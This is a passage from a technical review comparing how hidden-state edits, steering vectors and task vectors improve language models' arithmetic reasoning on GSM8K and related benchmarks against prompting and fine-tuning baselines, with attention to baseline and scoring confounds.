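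There are exceptions to the pattern. INTACT gained less on the 1-billion-parameter Llama than on the 8-billion one, although the smaller model had twice as many errors to fix. Its first training stage, in which the vectors learn to replace written steps, left the small model at 44.2%. The whole gain came from the second stage, which mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve some of the time. A weak model has more wrong answers, but fewer of them may be within its reach. (The 8-billion model's gain is also partly a matter of setup. It rarely stops writing without the vectors, and in its own chat format it starts from 78.4%, which cuts the gain to 5.2 points.)

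Venhoff and colleagues' edits don't follow the pattern. They raised the scores of four Qwen2.5 models by 16 to 26 points, though the models' starting scores ranged from 25% to 71.5%. A reasoning model chose each edit, so the base model's own score may have mattered less.

### Twelve tries on LLaMA-3-8B

Reporting the best of twelve variants overstates CRFT's typical gain most on LLaMA-3-8B. The average gain across all twelve is 16.7 points on LLaMA-2-7B, 8.9 on Mistral-7B, 7.9 on LLaMA-2-13B and 1.8 on LLaMA-3-8B. Eight of the variants left LLaMA-3-8B within 0.7 points of its unedited score of 64.5%, and ordinary ReFT gained 0.2 points. One variant scored 67.5%, and the other three scored between 70.6% and 71.0%, which is too far above the unedited score to be chance.

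The four variants that helped all chose positions by attention weight, while all six that used saliency failed. I doubt that the scoring method explains the difference, because the two methods did about equally well on the other three models, and LLaMA-3-8B got its best results on SVAMP with saliency. Huang and colleagues list only one training seed, so the difference could be random variation between runs.

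It is also odd that so many trained edits left the score almost unchanged. They may have changed hardly any answers, or they may have introduced as many errors as they fixed. Counting the answers that changed would show which.

### When the training solutions are worse than the model's own

A lack of room for improvement can make a gain small, but it can't make it negative. Ordinary low-rank ReFT has GSM8K results on nine combinations of model and setup, four from Huang and colleagues and five from Liang and colleagues. In order of unedited score, they are:

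| Model | Study | Unedited | Change with ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Huang | 14.6 | +14.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Huang | 30.9 | +7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Huang | 38.4 | +8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Huang | 64.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Liang | 80.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Liang | 87.3 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Liang | 95.1 | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Liang | 95.4 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Liang | 96.5 | −8.0 |

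This is the clearest evidence that the starting score matters. We would expect it if imitating the training solutions helps only a model whose own solutions are worse. The two studies used different training sets, so the exact crossing point means little.

Llama 3 8B appears twice, with unedited scores more than 15 points apart, so the starting score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Its best score with CRFT, 71.0%, is well below its unedited score in Liang and colleagues' setup.

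The starting score doesn't fully explain the differences between models either. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B start within half a point of each other, but ReFT lowered one model's score by 8.0 points and the other's by 1.8. The gap is wider on MATH500 with RED, which applies a nearly constant shift throughout the answer. RED lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.8 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by only 3.0. Both models are called Qwen, so "family" is a loose label, and a small difference between Llama and Qwen would be weak evidence about either family.

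Results on harder tests also show that Qwen3-8B's tiny gain from BREP isn't only due to having little room to improve. The model gets 18% of MATH500 and 13.5% of MathQA wrong, yet BREP changed its scores by only +0.6 and −0.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, gained 2.4 points on SVAMP even though it started at 94.4%. Liang and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other three, and the vector for Qwen3-8B stayed very short. The edit may have done little because training hardly changed the vector. A higher learning rate might have helped, or it might have done the same damage as RED.

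### Llama against Qwen

INTACT comes closest to comparing a matched pair of models. Tire and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are about the same size and start with scores of 75.8% and 77.6%. Llama gained 3.5 points and Qwen gained 2.1. On the three other sets of word problems, Llama gained 2.3 points and Qwen gained 0.5.

The two GSM8K gains differ by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. If the scores before and after an edit have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error at this level is about 2.3 points for one gain and about 3.3 for the difference between two. Detecting a true difference of 1.4 points would take over 7,000 questions. Even a clear difference could be due to either the model family or instruction training, which the Llama model had and the Qwen model did not.

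Which model family gains more also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to write. The next table gives the gain from INTACT on GSM8K, in points, for different token limits.

| Token limit | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 33.8 |
| 256 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 27.1 |
| 384 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| 512 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
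| 768 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Qwen gains the least of the four models with a limit of 768 tokens, but by far the most with a limit of 128, where its accuracy rises from 18.5% to 52.3%. The vectors shorten its average answer from 273 tokens to 145, compared with 261 to 195 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. They therefore mainly help Qwen reach roughly the same answers in fewer tokens. Anyone who tested only at 256 tokens would conclude that Qwen responds much better to this method than the other models do.

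Liang and colleagues compared the vectors that BREP learned for different models and found that those from different families were nearly at right angles. They conclude that a vector can't be transferred from one architecture to another. They are surely right, but the angles don't show whether the edits have the same effect. The 500th number in a Llama hidden state has no particular connection with the 500th in a Qwen hidden state, so even two edits with identical effects would most likely be nearly at right angles. The comparison is more informative within one model, where the vectors for easy and hard mathematics resembled each other more than either resembled a vector for commonsense reasoning.

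Isolating the effect of model family would require models of similar size from each family, either all with instruction training or all without it. They should start at about the same score under the same prompt, on a test where they have plenty of room to improve. Each model should get the same training data and the same amount of tuning, including of the learning rate, and be trained with several seeds. Each family should be represented by more than one model, since the two Qwen models responded so differently to ReFT. Varying the starting score within a family would also help, for example by training the edit on several saved checkpoints of one model. If the gain depended mainly on the starting score, a plot of gain against starting score should show checkpoints from two families on the same curve.

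In CRFT, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B allow a rough comparison between model families. They start at 38.4% and 30.9% and gain an average of 8.9 and 7.9 points, respectively. These results show no sign of a family effect, but LLaMA-2-13B has nearly twice as many parameters as Mistral-7B.

### AQuA and commonsense questions

Huang and colleagues also tested three of their models on AQuA and four commonsense datasets. The table gives the ReFT score followed by the average of eight CRFT variants.

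| Test | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 21.7 → 25.9 | 46.9 → 49.0 | 32.3 → 37.8 |
| BoolQ | 50.7 → 59.0 | 62.1 → 65.4 | 62.5 → 63.4 |
| SocialIQA | 61.2 → 63.5 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 64.6 → 68.7 |
| WinoGrande | 51.7 → 58.1 | 56.0 → 62.1 | 58.5 → 62.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 58.6 → 58.6 | 66.0 → 72.8 | 63.8 → 68.6 |

These leads are over another edit. Gains over the unedited model can't be calculated because it has no scores here. The lead doesn't shrink on the stronger model, LLaMA-3-8B, which has the largest lead on SocialIQA and OpenBookQA, although most CRFT variants didn't improve its GSM8K score. The AQuA leads are all within the margin of error for a test of about 250 questions.

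No model family clearly gains more than the others. LLaMA-2-7B's biggest lead is on BoolQ, where its accuracy with ReFT was at the level of guessing, so choosing different positions may only have repaired a failed edit. Results also vary a lot between variants. Mistral-7B's scores on SocialIQA ranged from 62.9% to 75.6%, a spread three times its average lead.

Liang and colleagues tested BREP edits trained on mathematics on PIQA, a commonsense benchmark. Compared with the unedited models, scores rose from 42.4% to 60.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 67.9% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 40.1% to 42.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.7% to 53.9% for Qwen3-14B.

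A model that scores 40% on questions with two options is probably failing to give an answer the scoring program can read, so the apparently large difference between model families may come from answer format. A mathematics edit has no obvious way to teach a model about pillows and trash bags, but it could easily change how the answer ends. RED's effect was even more uneven. It raised Llama 3 8B to 63.9% and lowered Qwen3-8B to 23.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. To separate changes in format from changes in knowledge, we would need to know how many answers contained a readable choice before and after each edit.

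### Two Pythia models

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared two small models from the Pythia series, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The same developer trained both on the same text, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than most.

They ran the model on each GSM8K problem twice, once after three worked examples with reasoning and once without examples. In both runs they took the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 2 and broke it down into features with sparse autoencoders. They picked the features that differed most between the two runs and, in the run without examples, set them to their values from the run with examples. They then turned the features back into a hidden state and let the model continue. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

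In the larger model, replacing two features raised the log-probability by about 2.5 with one size of autoencoder and 3.2 with another. Replacing more features raised it slightly less. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same patch usually lowered the log-probability, by as much as 8 on average when it replaced many features. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning features carry over only in a sufficiently large model.

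A rise of 3.2 makes the correct answer about 25 times as probable, if the logarithm is natural. But an answer that goes from one in a million to 25 in a million will still almost never appear. The paper doesn't report how many problems either model solved, with or without the patch.

The two models differ in size and were also patched at different relative depths. Layer 2 is a third of the way through the 6-layer model but near the bottom of the 32-layer one, so the larger model had many more layers in which to use the new state or recover from a bad one. Patching both at the same relative depth would make the comparison fairer.

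In the larger model, patching randomly chosen features often worked better than patching the ones that differed most, which also makes it doubtful that the patch works by transferring reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful information is spread over many features. But most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any given moment, so patching a random handful should change very little. The gain might instead come from passing the state through the autoencoder, whose output never exactly matches its input. A simple check would be to do that without replacing any features.

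The prompt is also limited to 256 tokens, which is tight for three worked examples and a new question. If the limit cut off the question, the features from that run couldn't have contained any information about it.

So this is weak evidence for a minimum size, and two models are too few to locate one anyway. SmolLM2-360M, which is between them in size, gained half a point on GSM8K from cache steering, well within what chance could produce.

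### Worked examples in the test prompt

Chen and colleagues derived an edit from worked examples. Huang and colleagues instead kept worked examples in the prompt while training CRFT, which tests whether the edit still helps a model that has already seen how a solution should look. They used LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K and chose which positions to edit by how much each attends to itself.

| Examples in the prompt | Unedited | One shared edit | Separate edits | Best gain |
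|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 29.6 | – | 15.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.7 | 32.6 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 9.8 |

Going from no worked examples to two raises the unedited score by 5.9 points, but raises the edited score only from 29.6% to 30.3% at best. The gain from editing falls from 15.0 to 9.8 points entirely because the unedited score is higher.

With two examples, the edited model scores well below the 35% or so we would expect if the edit and the examples helped in unrelated ways and their benefits roughly added up. The two therefore seem to provide much of the same thing, most likely the form of the solution. The edit was trained on about 7,000 worked solutions, so two more in the prompt add little about how to lay one out. But the edit still adds 9.8 points when the prompt already has two examples, so it must do something that two examples don't.

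Huang and colleagues didn't try more than two examples because they ran out of memory. Testing more would have been useful, because the baseline was still rising. If it kept gaining about 3 points per example, it would reach the edited score after about five, but two steps are far too few to extrapolate from confidently.

In the column for one shared edit, the same function applies to every selected position. In the column for separate edits, one function applies to selected positions in the examples and another to those in the question. Huang and colleagues reason that the examples and the question should need different changes, because examples affect the answer indirectly, by conveying the kind of task, whereas a number in the question affects it directly.

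The paper says the results prove that separate edits are necessary, but their advantage is 3.9 points with one worked example, just above the margin of error of about 3.5, and 1.3 points with two, well within it. Separate edits also have twice as many trained parameters.

The advantage could also have a more mundane cause. If CRFT fills its 14 positions per layer from the start of the prompt, a worked example could use them all and leave the question unedited, whereas a separate edit for the question would always reach it. I'm more surprised by how well the shared edit does. It scores about 29% whether the prompt begins with the question or with one or two examples, which would make sense if much of its effect came from the first few tokens, whatever they are.

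### Examples used to build a vector

The worked examples used to build a steering vector are not in the prompt when the model answers a test question. For GSM8K, Belitsky and colleagues built their cache vectors from pairs of prompts with five examples each. For each prompt, they picked as examples the training questions most similar in meaning to the question at its end.

The paper tested Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Challenge with one to ten examples per prompt. Accuracy was highest with one example (55.8%) and lowest with three (52.4%), and it recovered with more. The paper suggests that the vector is sensitive to which examples go into it. But the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 4 points, so all of this variation could be noise.

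The number of worked examples may matter little, because subtracting one prompt in a pair from the other removes the information about the task and leaves mainly the signal that solutions come with steps. A single example can already give that signal. Nobody has reported the same comparison on GSM8K, where cache steering barely changed the scores anyway.

### Can one position stand in for several examples?

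On simple tasks, a hidden state copied into one position can replace a set of examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "big → small, hot → cold, up →", where the examples imply a rule. They saved the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer, which they call a task vector, and copied it to the arrow in a prompt that had a new word and no examples. The models then applied the rule to the new word with most of the accuracy they had when the examples were in the prompt. The saved state came from a run with a different word, so it couldn't contain the answer.

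In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the effect to a small number of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then summed the averages to get a "function vector". Adding this vector to the last token of a prompt without examples made the model carry out the task.

The tasks in both studies mostly have answers of about one word, such as an antonym, a plural or a translation. A model can often compute the opposite of "up" within one column of the grid, so it only needs a signal for which rule to apply. A GSM8K problem also requires intermediate totals, and identifying the task doesn't produce them. A vector at one position could at most start the model on a written solution and perhaps set its style, and the model would still have to work out the steps.

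The multi-step experiments closest to a task vector fit this view. Belitsky and colleagues' cache vectors also come from the last token of prompts with worked examples, and they added an average of 0.1 points on GSM8K. This isn't quite a fair test, because their subtraction removes the task itself and the models were already writing steps. With a direct prompt, Mehrafarin and Konstas raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 9% to 32% by rotating one state to an average direction, while a CoT prompt reached 85%. That direction came from the model's own chains of thought on the same test questions, not from worked examples. Chen and colleagues moved the effect of three worked examples through a single position, but they measured only log-probabilities.

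So there is some sign that the state at one position can carry the instruction to write out a solution, but not that it can carry everything several worked examples provide. A direct test would be to save the last state of GSM8K prompts with one, two, four and eight examples, average it over many questions for each number of examples, and copy each average into a prompt without examples. The resulting scores could then be compared with the same model's scores when the examples are in the prompt. LLaMA-2-7B would be a poor choice because two examples raise its score by only 5.9 points, so there would be little gain to reproduce.

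## How the gains compare with prompting

Changing a prompt is much easier than changing a hidden state, so an edit is useful in practice only if it does something a good prompt can't. It is hard to tell whether any edit does, because studies report different scores for the same unedited model. The table gives these scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply.

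| Study | What the model receives | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tire and colleagues | Question only | 72.3% | 754 |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Question in chat template | 76.3% | 185 |
| Belitsky and colleagues | The same, with "Let's think step by step" | 77.6% | 179 |
| Tire and colleagues | Question in chat template | 78.4% | 186 |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | CoT prompt | 84.6% | about 170 |
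| Liang and colleagues | Chat template, general instruction, "Let's think step by step" | 87.3% | – |

The scores span 15.0 points, while the margin of error for comparing any two of them is about 3 points. Of the 13 GSM8K gains listed earlier for CRFT, BREP and INTACT, 12 are smaller than that 15.0-point spread. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score varies about as much, from 64.5% in Huang and colleagues' experiments to 80.0% in Liang and colleagues'.

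### Why the baselines differ

The lowest score is partly due to the model not stopping after it had solved the problem. When the prompt was only the question, 97.1% of Llama 3.1's answers ran into the 768-token limit. When Tire and colleagues scored the same answers cut off at 384 tokens, accuracy was 76.3%. So on balance the model lost about 53 correct answers by continuing to write. The scoring program looks for an explicit final answer and otherwise takes the last number, which may come from text the model wrote after solving the problem.

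The chat template mostly fixes this. With it, the model writes about 185 tokens in both studies that report a length, and the two scores, 76.3% and 78.4%, are close enough that the difference could be chance.

In Belitsky and colleagues' test, asking for steps added only 1.2 points and made the answers slightly shorter, presumably because the model was already writing steps. Yet other studies that used CoT prompts with this model reported 79.3% (He and colleagues), 79.6% (Xu and colleagues), 84.6% and 87.3%. The highest is 9.7 points above the 77.6% in the table. Extra steps are unlikely to explain Mehrafarin and colleagues' higher score, because their chains of thought are no longer than Belitsky and colleagues' answers.

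A more likely reason is how the answers end and how the scoring program reads them. Belitsky and colleagues take the last number in the output as the answer, and argue that correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right tend to cancel out. That seems doubtful, because a stray number at the end can easily get a correct answer marked wrong but should rarely match the correct answer by chance. In their follow-up study, Mehrafarin and Konstas told the model to finish its reasoning with a final answer, which makes the last number much more reliable for scoring, and the model scored 85%.

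Liang and colleagues' setup also differs in that the prompt opens with a general instruction to complete the request, and the program stops Llama from repeating any sequence of five tokens. The repetition rule prevents loops, but it can also prevent the model from restating an equation, so its overall effect is hard to guess. Running each study's scoring program on one saved set of answers would show how much of the spread comes from scoring alone.

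The gap for Llama 3 8B is harder to explain. The prompts in both studies included an instruction to reason step by step, so that can't be the main cause. Liang and colleagues used the chat template, which may have helped, and the scoring may also differ.

### INTACT and the chat template

With INTACT's 16 inserted vectors, Llama 3.1 8B scores 83.6% on GSM8K. That is 11.3 points above its score with the bare question, but only 5.2 above its score with the chat template. So formatting the question the way the model expects gives more than half of the 11.3-point gain without any training.

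Tire and colleagues ran the same check on two smaller Llama models and on three other sets of word problems (SVAMP, MultiArith and GSM-Hard). GSM-Hard has GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Bare question | Chat template | With vectors | Gain over bare | Gain over template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GSM8K | 44.0 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
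| 3B | GSM8K | 75.8 | 71.6 | 79.3 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 8B | GSM8K | 72.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| 1B | Three others | 47.8 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 3B | Three others | 66.5 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 8B | Three others | 53.9 | 69.6 | 72.1 | 18.2 | 2.5 |

The biggest change is in the last row, where the gain falls from 18.2 points to 2.5. But the template lowered the 3B model's GSM8K score by 4.2 points, so using it as the only baseline would have made INTACT look better on that model.

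Whichever prompt did better is a reasonable baseline for the vectors. Against that baseline, the vectors gain 1.4, 3.5 and 5.2 points on GSM8K and between 2.3 and 2.5 points on the other three sets. The 1B model's gain on GSM8K could be due to chance, while the 8B model's is probably real.

The chat template alone shortens the output about as much as the vectors do, or more. The 8B model's output drops from 754 tokens to 182 with the vectors and to 186 with the template. Counting the 16 inserted positions, INTACT is slightly longer. The two smaller models write less with the template than with the vectors.

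The vectors beat both prompts on accuracy, but neither prompt included an instruction to reason in steps. The nearest thing to a comparison with a CoT prompt is in SoftCoT's evaluation setup, where INTACT scored 82.3% and Xu and colleagues had measured 79.6% with a CoT prompt. The 2.7-point difference is within the margin of error, and the scores come from different research groups.

### Steering vectors and CoT prompts

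Zhang and Viteri (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave two models about 300 questions, 100 of them from GSM8K's training set. Each question appeared twice, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer immediately. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of hidden states at one layer.

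The continuous edit adds the vector at every generation step, in layer 13 of Llama 3 8B or layer 10 of Mistral 7B. The single edit adds it once, while the model processes the prompt, in layer 16 of Llama or layer 15 of Mistral, and at 20 times the strength.

Zhang and Viteri don't say which prompt positions the single edit changes. It may change only the last one, but if the code adds the vector to the layer's whole output, it changes every position. "Single" could therefore mean one pass through the prompt rather than one hidden state.

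The next table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | SAT Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | CoT prompt | 73.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 59.1 |
| | Single edit | 79.2 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 61.4 |
| | Continuous edit | 78.3 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 62.7 |
| Mistral 7B | CoT prompt | 50.7 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 |
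| | Single edit | 51.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 38.7 |
| | Continuous edit | 48.2 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.3 |

An edit beat the CoT prompt in 10 of 16 comparisons, lost in five and tied in one. On average over the four tests, each edit scored 1 to 2 points higher than the prompt. Llama's gains on GSM8K and Mistral's gain from the single edit on ARC-Challenge are unlikely to be due to chance, if the full test sets were used.

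But Zhang and Viteri searched for the best layer and strength for each edit, and reported results for only one CoT prompt. With that prompt, Llama scored 73.9% on GSM8K, 6 points below what Liang and colleagues got from the same model with a different prompt and no edit. Even the best score with an edit, 79.2%, is slightly below Liang and colleagues' result. So the vectors may be making up for a mediocre prompt.

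There is also no score for either model without the edit or the CoT prompt, so we can't tell how much the edit or the prompt helped. The models may already have been writing steps without them. In one printed example, four schools each send two basketball teams, and each team has five players and a coach. Mistral answers in steps both with and without the edit. Without it, Mistral multiplies the four schools by one team of 6 and gets 24. With the edit, it includes both teams and gets 48.

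Other edits also perform about as well as a CoT prompt. Cache steering raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across four tests, compared with 1.4 for the prompt. Patching a hidden state into a direct prompt produced much larger gains, but these were measured against a prompt that told the model not to write steps. Patches from the best fixed location still scored below the CoT prompt.

### A prompt also changes hidden states

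Edits and prompts can have similar effects, which makes sense, since a prompt also changes the hidden states of the later tokens that attend to it.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change directly. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, then ran the same answer text through the model again without the instruction. At answer token $i$ and a given layer, the instruction's effect is

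$$\Delta_i = A_i^{\text{with}} - A_i^{\text{without}}$$

where $A_i$ is the hidden state. Adding $\Delta_i$ to the state without the instruction gives exactly the state with it. In this sense every prompt is an edit, though usually one that changes many positions and layers.

Instructions changed the hidden states of some tokens much more than others. For example, an instruction that made Llama-3.2-3B flatter the user strongly changed the layer 16 states of some tokens and hardly affected others. The pattern was similar for other instructions and models. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token it is applied to, so it imitates a prompt poorly.

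Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the hidden state it is about to change:

$$A_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot A_i + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If $w\cdot A_i + b$ is negative, the token gets no edit. These edits beat other steering methods on three benchmarks and did well against prompting on two of them. The benchmarks test whether a text shows a trait or concept, so they don't measure whether the method would help with arithmetic.

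Measuring $\Delta_i$ for "Let's think step by step" would be a good test of whether a few edits could replace a CoT prompt. If most of the change fell on the first few answer tokens, that would support the idea that they could, because the prompt would mainly be getting the solution started. This result seems plausible, since the instruction has less to add once both runs contain the same written steps. A large change at every calculation would suggest that the prompt has a continuing effect that a brief edit would miss.

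### Can one position replace a prompt?

In *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), Zhu and Zhu gave a partly mathematical answer. They asked whether changing one existing token could have the same effect on a single attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt.

Suppose the last prompt token has an attention weight of 1, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and a value of 2. An added token has weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute $1\times2 + 3\times6 = 20$ to the head's weighted sum, with a total weight of 4. A single token with weight 4 and value 5 contributes the same. If the rest of the prompt has weight 4 and value 1, the head's output is $(4+20)/8 = 3$ in both cases.

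So the edit has to change the last token's key to make its weight 4, and change its value to 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that adding one vector can do both, provided that some change to the hidden state alters the token's attention weight but not its value.

The match holds for one head while everything else stays fixed. A later token with a different query might give the two original tokens weights of 2 and 1, and the merged token would then usually have the wrong weight or value. The proof shows that the match still holds after some changes of query, and that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from those cases. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the error generally grew as the prompt got longer. One position can therefore replace a short instruction at some points in the answer, but the proof doesn't show that it can do so for a whole solution.

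The second half of the study tests this on full answers from four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers add an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four, and compare this with prompting and with steering throughout the answer. The short edit often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' other abilities.

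None of the tasks tests whether an edit makes a model reason. Three concern safety, sentiment and politeness. The other two use MATH-500 problems, but the goal is to make the model box its final answer or write it as plain text. Accuracy on MATH-500 and on a harder version of MMLU is measured only to check that steering hasn't damaged the model. In one experiment, the researchers chose the steering strength that controlled behavior best while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's accuracy.

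The formatting result still matters for GSM8K, because an edit at one position, before the model has written anything, can change how it presents the answer at the end of a whole solution. Any experiment that extracts the answer by its position or format could count that change as better reasoning.

Prompting worked well for boxed answers, sentiment and politeness, while steering had more effect on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that these models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so a request for plain text goes against that tendency. If so, edits may be most useful when a model doesn't readily follow an instruction. Recent models will usually write out the steps of a word problem when asked.

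### When an edit could be worth having

Replacing "Let's think step by step" with an edit saves only a handful of prompt tokens, compared with an answer of about 180 tokens. Replacing several long worked examples could save much more. If the same examples come before every question, though, a program can store their keys and values once and reuse them. An edit would still save memory and give the model fewer positions to attend to. A steering vector can also be reused across questions, but someone has to make and tune it for each model, and it requires access to the model's internals.

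A better reason to use an edit would be that it improves accuracy when added to a CoT prompt. In Belitsky and colleagues' experiments, adding the cache edit to the prompt raised accuracy in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test, lowered it in five, and made no difference in one. The average gain over the prompt alone was 0.6 points, and the largest was 2.4. A small benefit is likely, unless the researchers used the test questions to choose the edit's settings.

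Adding a CoT prompt to cache steering can also lower accuracy. On part of the MATH dataset, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.2% with neither, 73.6% with cache steering alone, 62.7% with the prompt alone, and 65.0% with both.

BREP has the best result of this kind. Its gain of 4.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B comes on top of a CoT prompt and the highest baseline in the first table, so a poor prompt is an unlikely explanation. (The prompts for the two Qwen3 models contain no instruction to reason and turn off their long-reasoning mode, so BREP's gains there are not gains over a CoT prompt.)

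Edits may also help models that respond poorly to prompts. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, did better on GSM8K with Huang and colleagues' trained edit and no worked examples than with two worked examples and no edit, though the edit was trained on thousands of solutions.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

The basic experiment needs four conditions: the model alone, with a chain-of-thought prompt, with the edit, and with both. All four should use the same chat template, decoding settings and scoring program, and the prompts should ask for the final answer in the same form.

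The token limit should be high enough for nearly every answer to finish. Researchers should also report accuracy at several lower limits, since an edit may only make the model reach the same answer sooner.

Prompts should get as much tuning as edits. If the researchers try 20 combinations of layer and strength on held-out training problems, they should try 20 prompts on the same problems, including some without a template, given how the template affected the 3B Llama. They should not use the test questions to choose either the edit or the prompt.

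Finally, the researchers should publish the result for every question. At about 80% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the margin of error on GSM8K's 1,319 problems is about 2.2 points. One run could therefore confirm a gain like BREP's on Llama 3.1, but not the 0.6 points that cache steering adds to a CoT prompt, which would take roughly 18,000 problems to detect.

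## How the gains compare with fine-tuning and with edits at every position

Researchers who test an edit against fine-tuning usually choose LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $M$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$M' = M + BA$$

Full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers.

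Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate written solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Either can be used to train a LoRA, the full set of weights or an edit, so a comparison that changes the training signal or the data along with the method doesn't show what the edit itself contributes.

### Imitating GSM8K solutions on LLaMA-2-7B

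Huang and colleagues compared CRFT with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. The closest match for full fine-tuning is in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, where Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained all of LLaMA-2-7B's weights on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. The last two rows of the table come from their paper.

| Method | Trained parameters, as a share of the model | GSM8K accuracy |
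|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 14.6 |
| ReFT | 0.031% | 29.0 |
| CRFT, best of twelve variants | 0.016% | 32.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.103% | 36.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.826% | 38.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 41.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with extra solutions | 100% | 51.2 |

CRFT's best variant achieves about two-thirds of full fine-tuning's 27-point gain, while the two LoRAs achieve 82% and 89% of it. The gap between the larger LoRA and full fine-tuning could be due to chance. However, CRFT matches RoSA and SpA, which train about 0.8% of the model's weights and scored between 29.6% and 32.8%.

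These shares are rough because the setups differ. Huang and colleagues trained the chat version of the model, while Yuan and colleagues trained the base version. Both papers give 14.6% as the starting score, but Yuan and colleagues use Meta's published result with eight worked examples, while Huang and colleagues report it as the chat version's score with none. The match may be a coincidence, since 14.6% is plausible given the chat version's scores with one and two examples (16.2% and 20.5%). If Huang and colleagues took the published figure, CRFT's 18.2-point gain is the difference between the scores of two different models.

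To make the extra solutions in the last row, Yuan and colleagues had five fine-tuned models write 100 solutions to each training problem, then kept the correct ones and dropped any that repeated the same calculations. Without any new problems, the extra solutions raised accuracy by 9.6 points, more than the 8.8-point gap between CRFT and ordinary full fine-tuning. Nobody has trained CRFT on the larger set, and it has so few parameters that it might not benefit fully from the extra solutions.

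Full fine-tuning, like editing hidden states, helps stronger models less. It added 27 points to LLaMA-2-7B, 21 to the 13-billion-parameter version and 6 to the 70-billion one.

### LoRA on models that already do well

Liang and colleagues compared BREP with LoRA on five stronger models, all of which start at 80% or more on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, BREP | MATH500, unedited | MATH500, LoRA | MATH500, BREP |
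|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 40.4 | 39.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 | 87.9 | 91.6 | 59.8 | 43.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.4 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.5 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

Across all five tests, including SVAMP, MathQA and AMC23, BREP beat LoRA in 20 of 25 comparisons, lost three and tied two. But LoRA is a weak baseline here. It raised no model's GSM8K score by more than 1.1 points, and it cut Llama 3.1's MATH500 score by 16 points. On the Qwen models, BREP's lead on GSM8K is at most half a point, or about seven problems.

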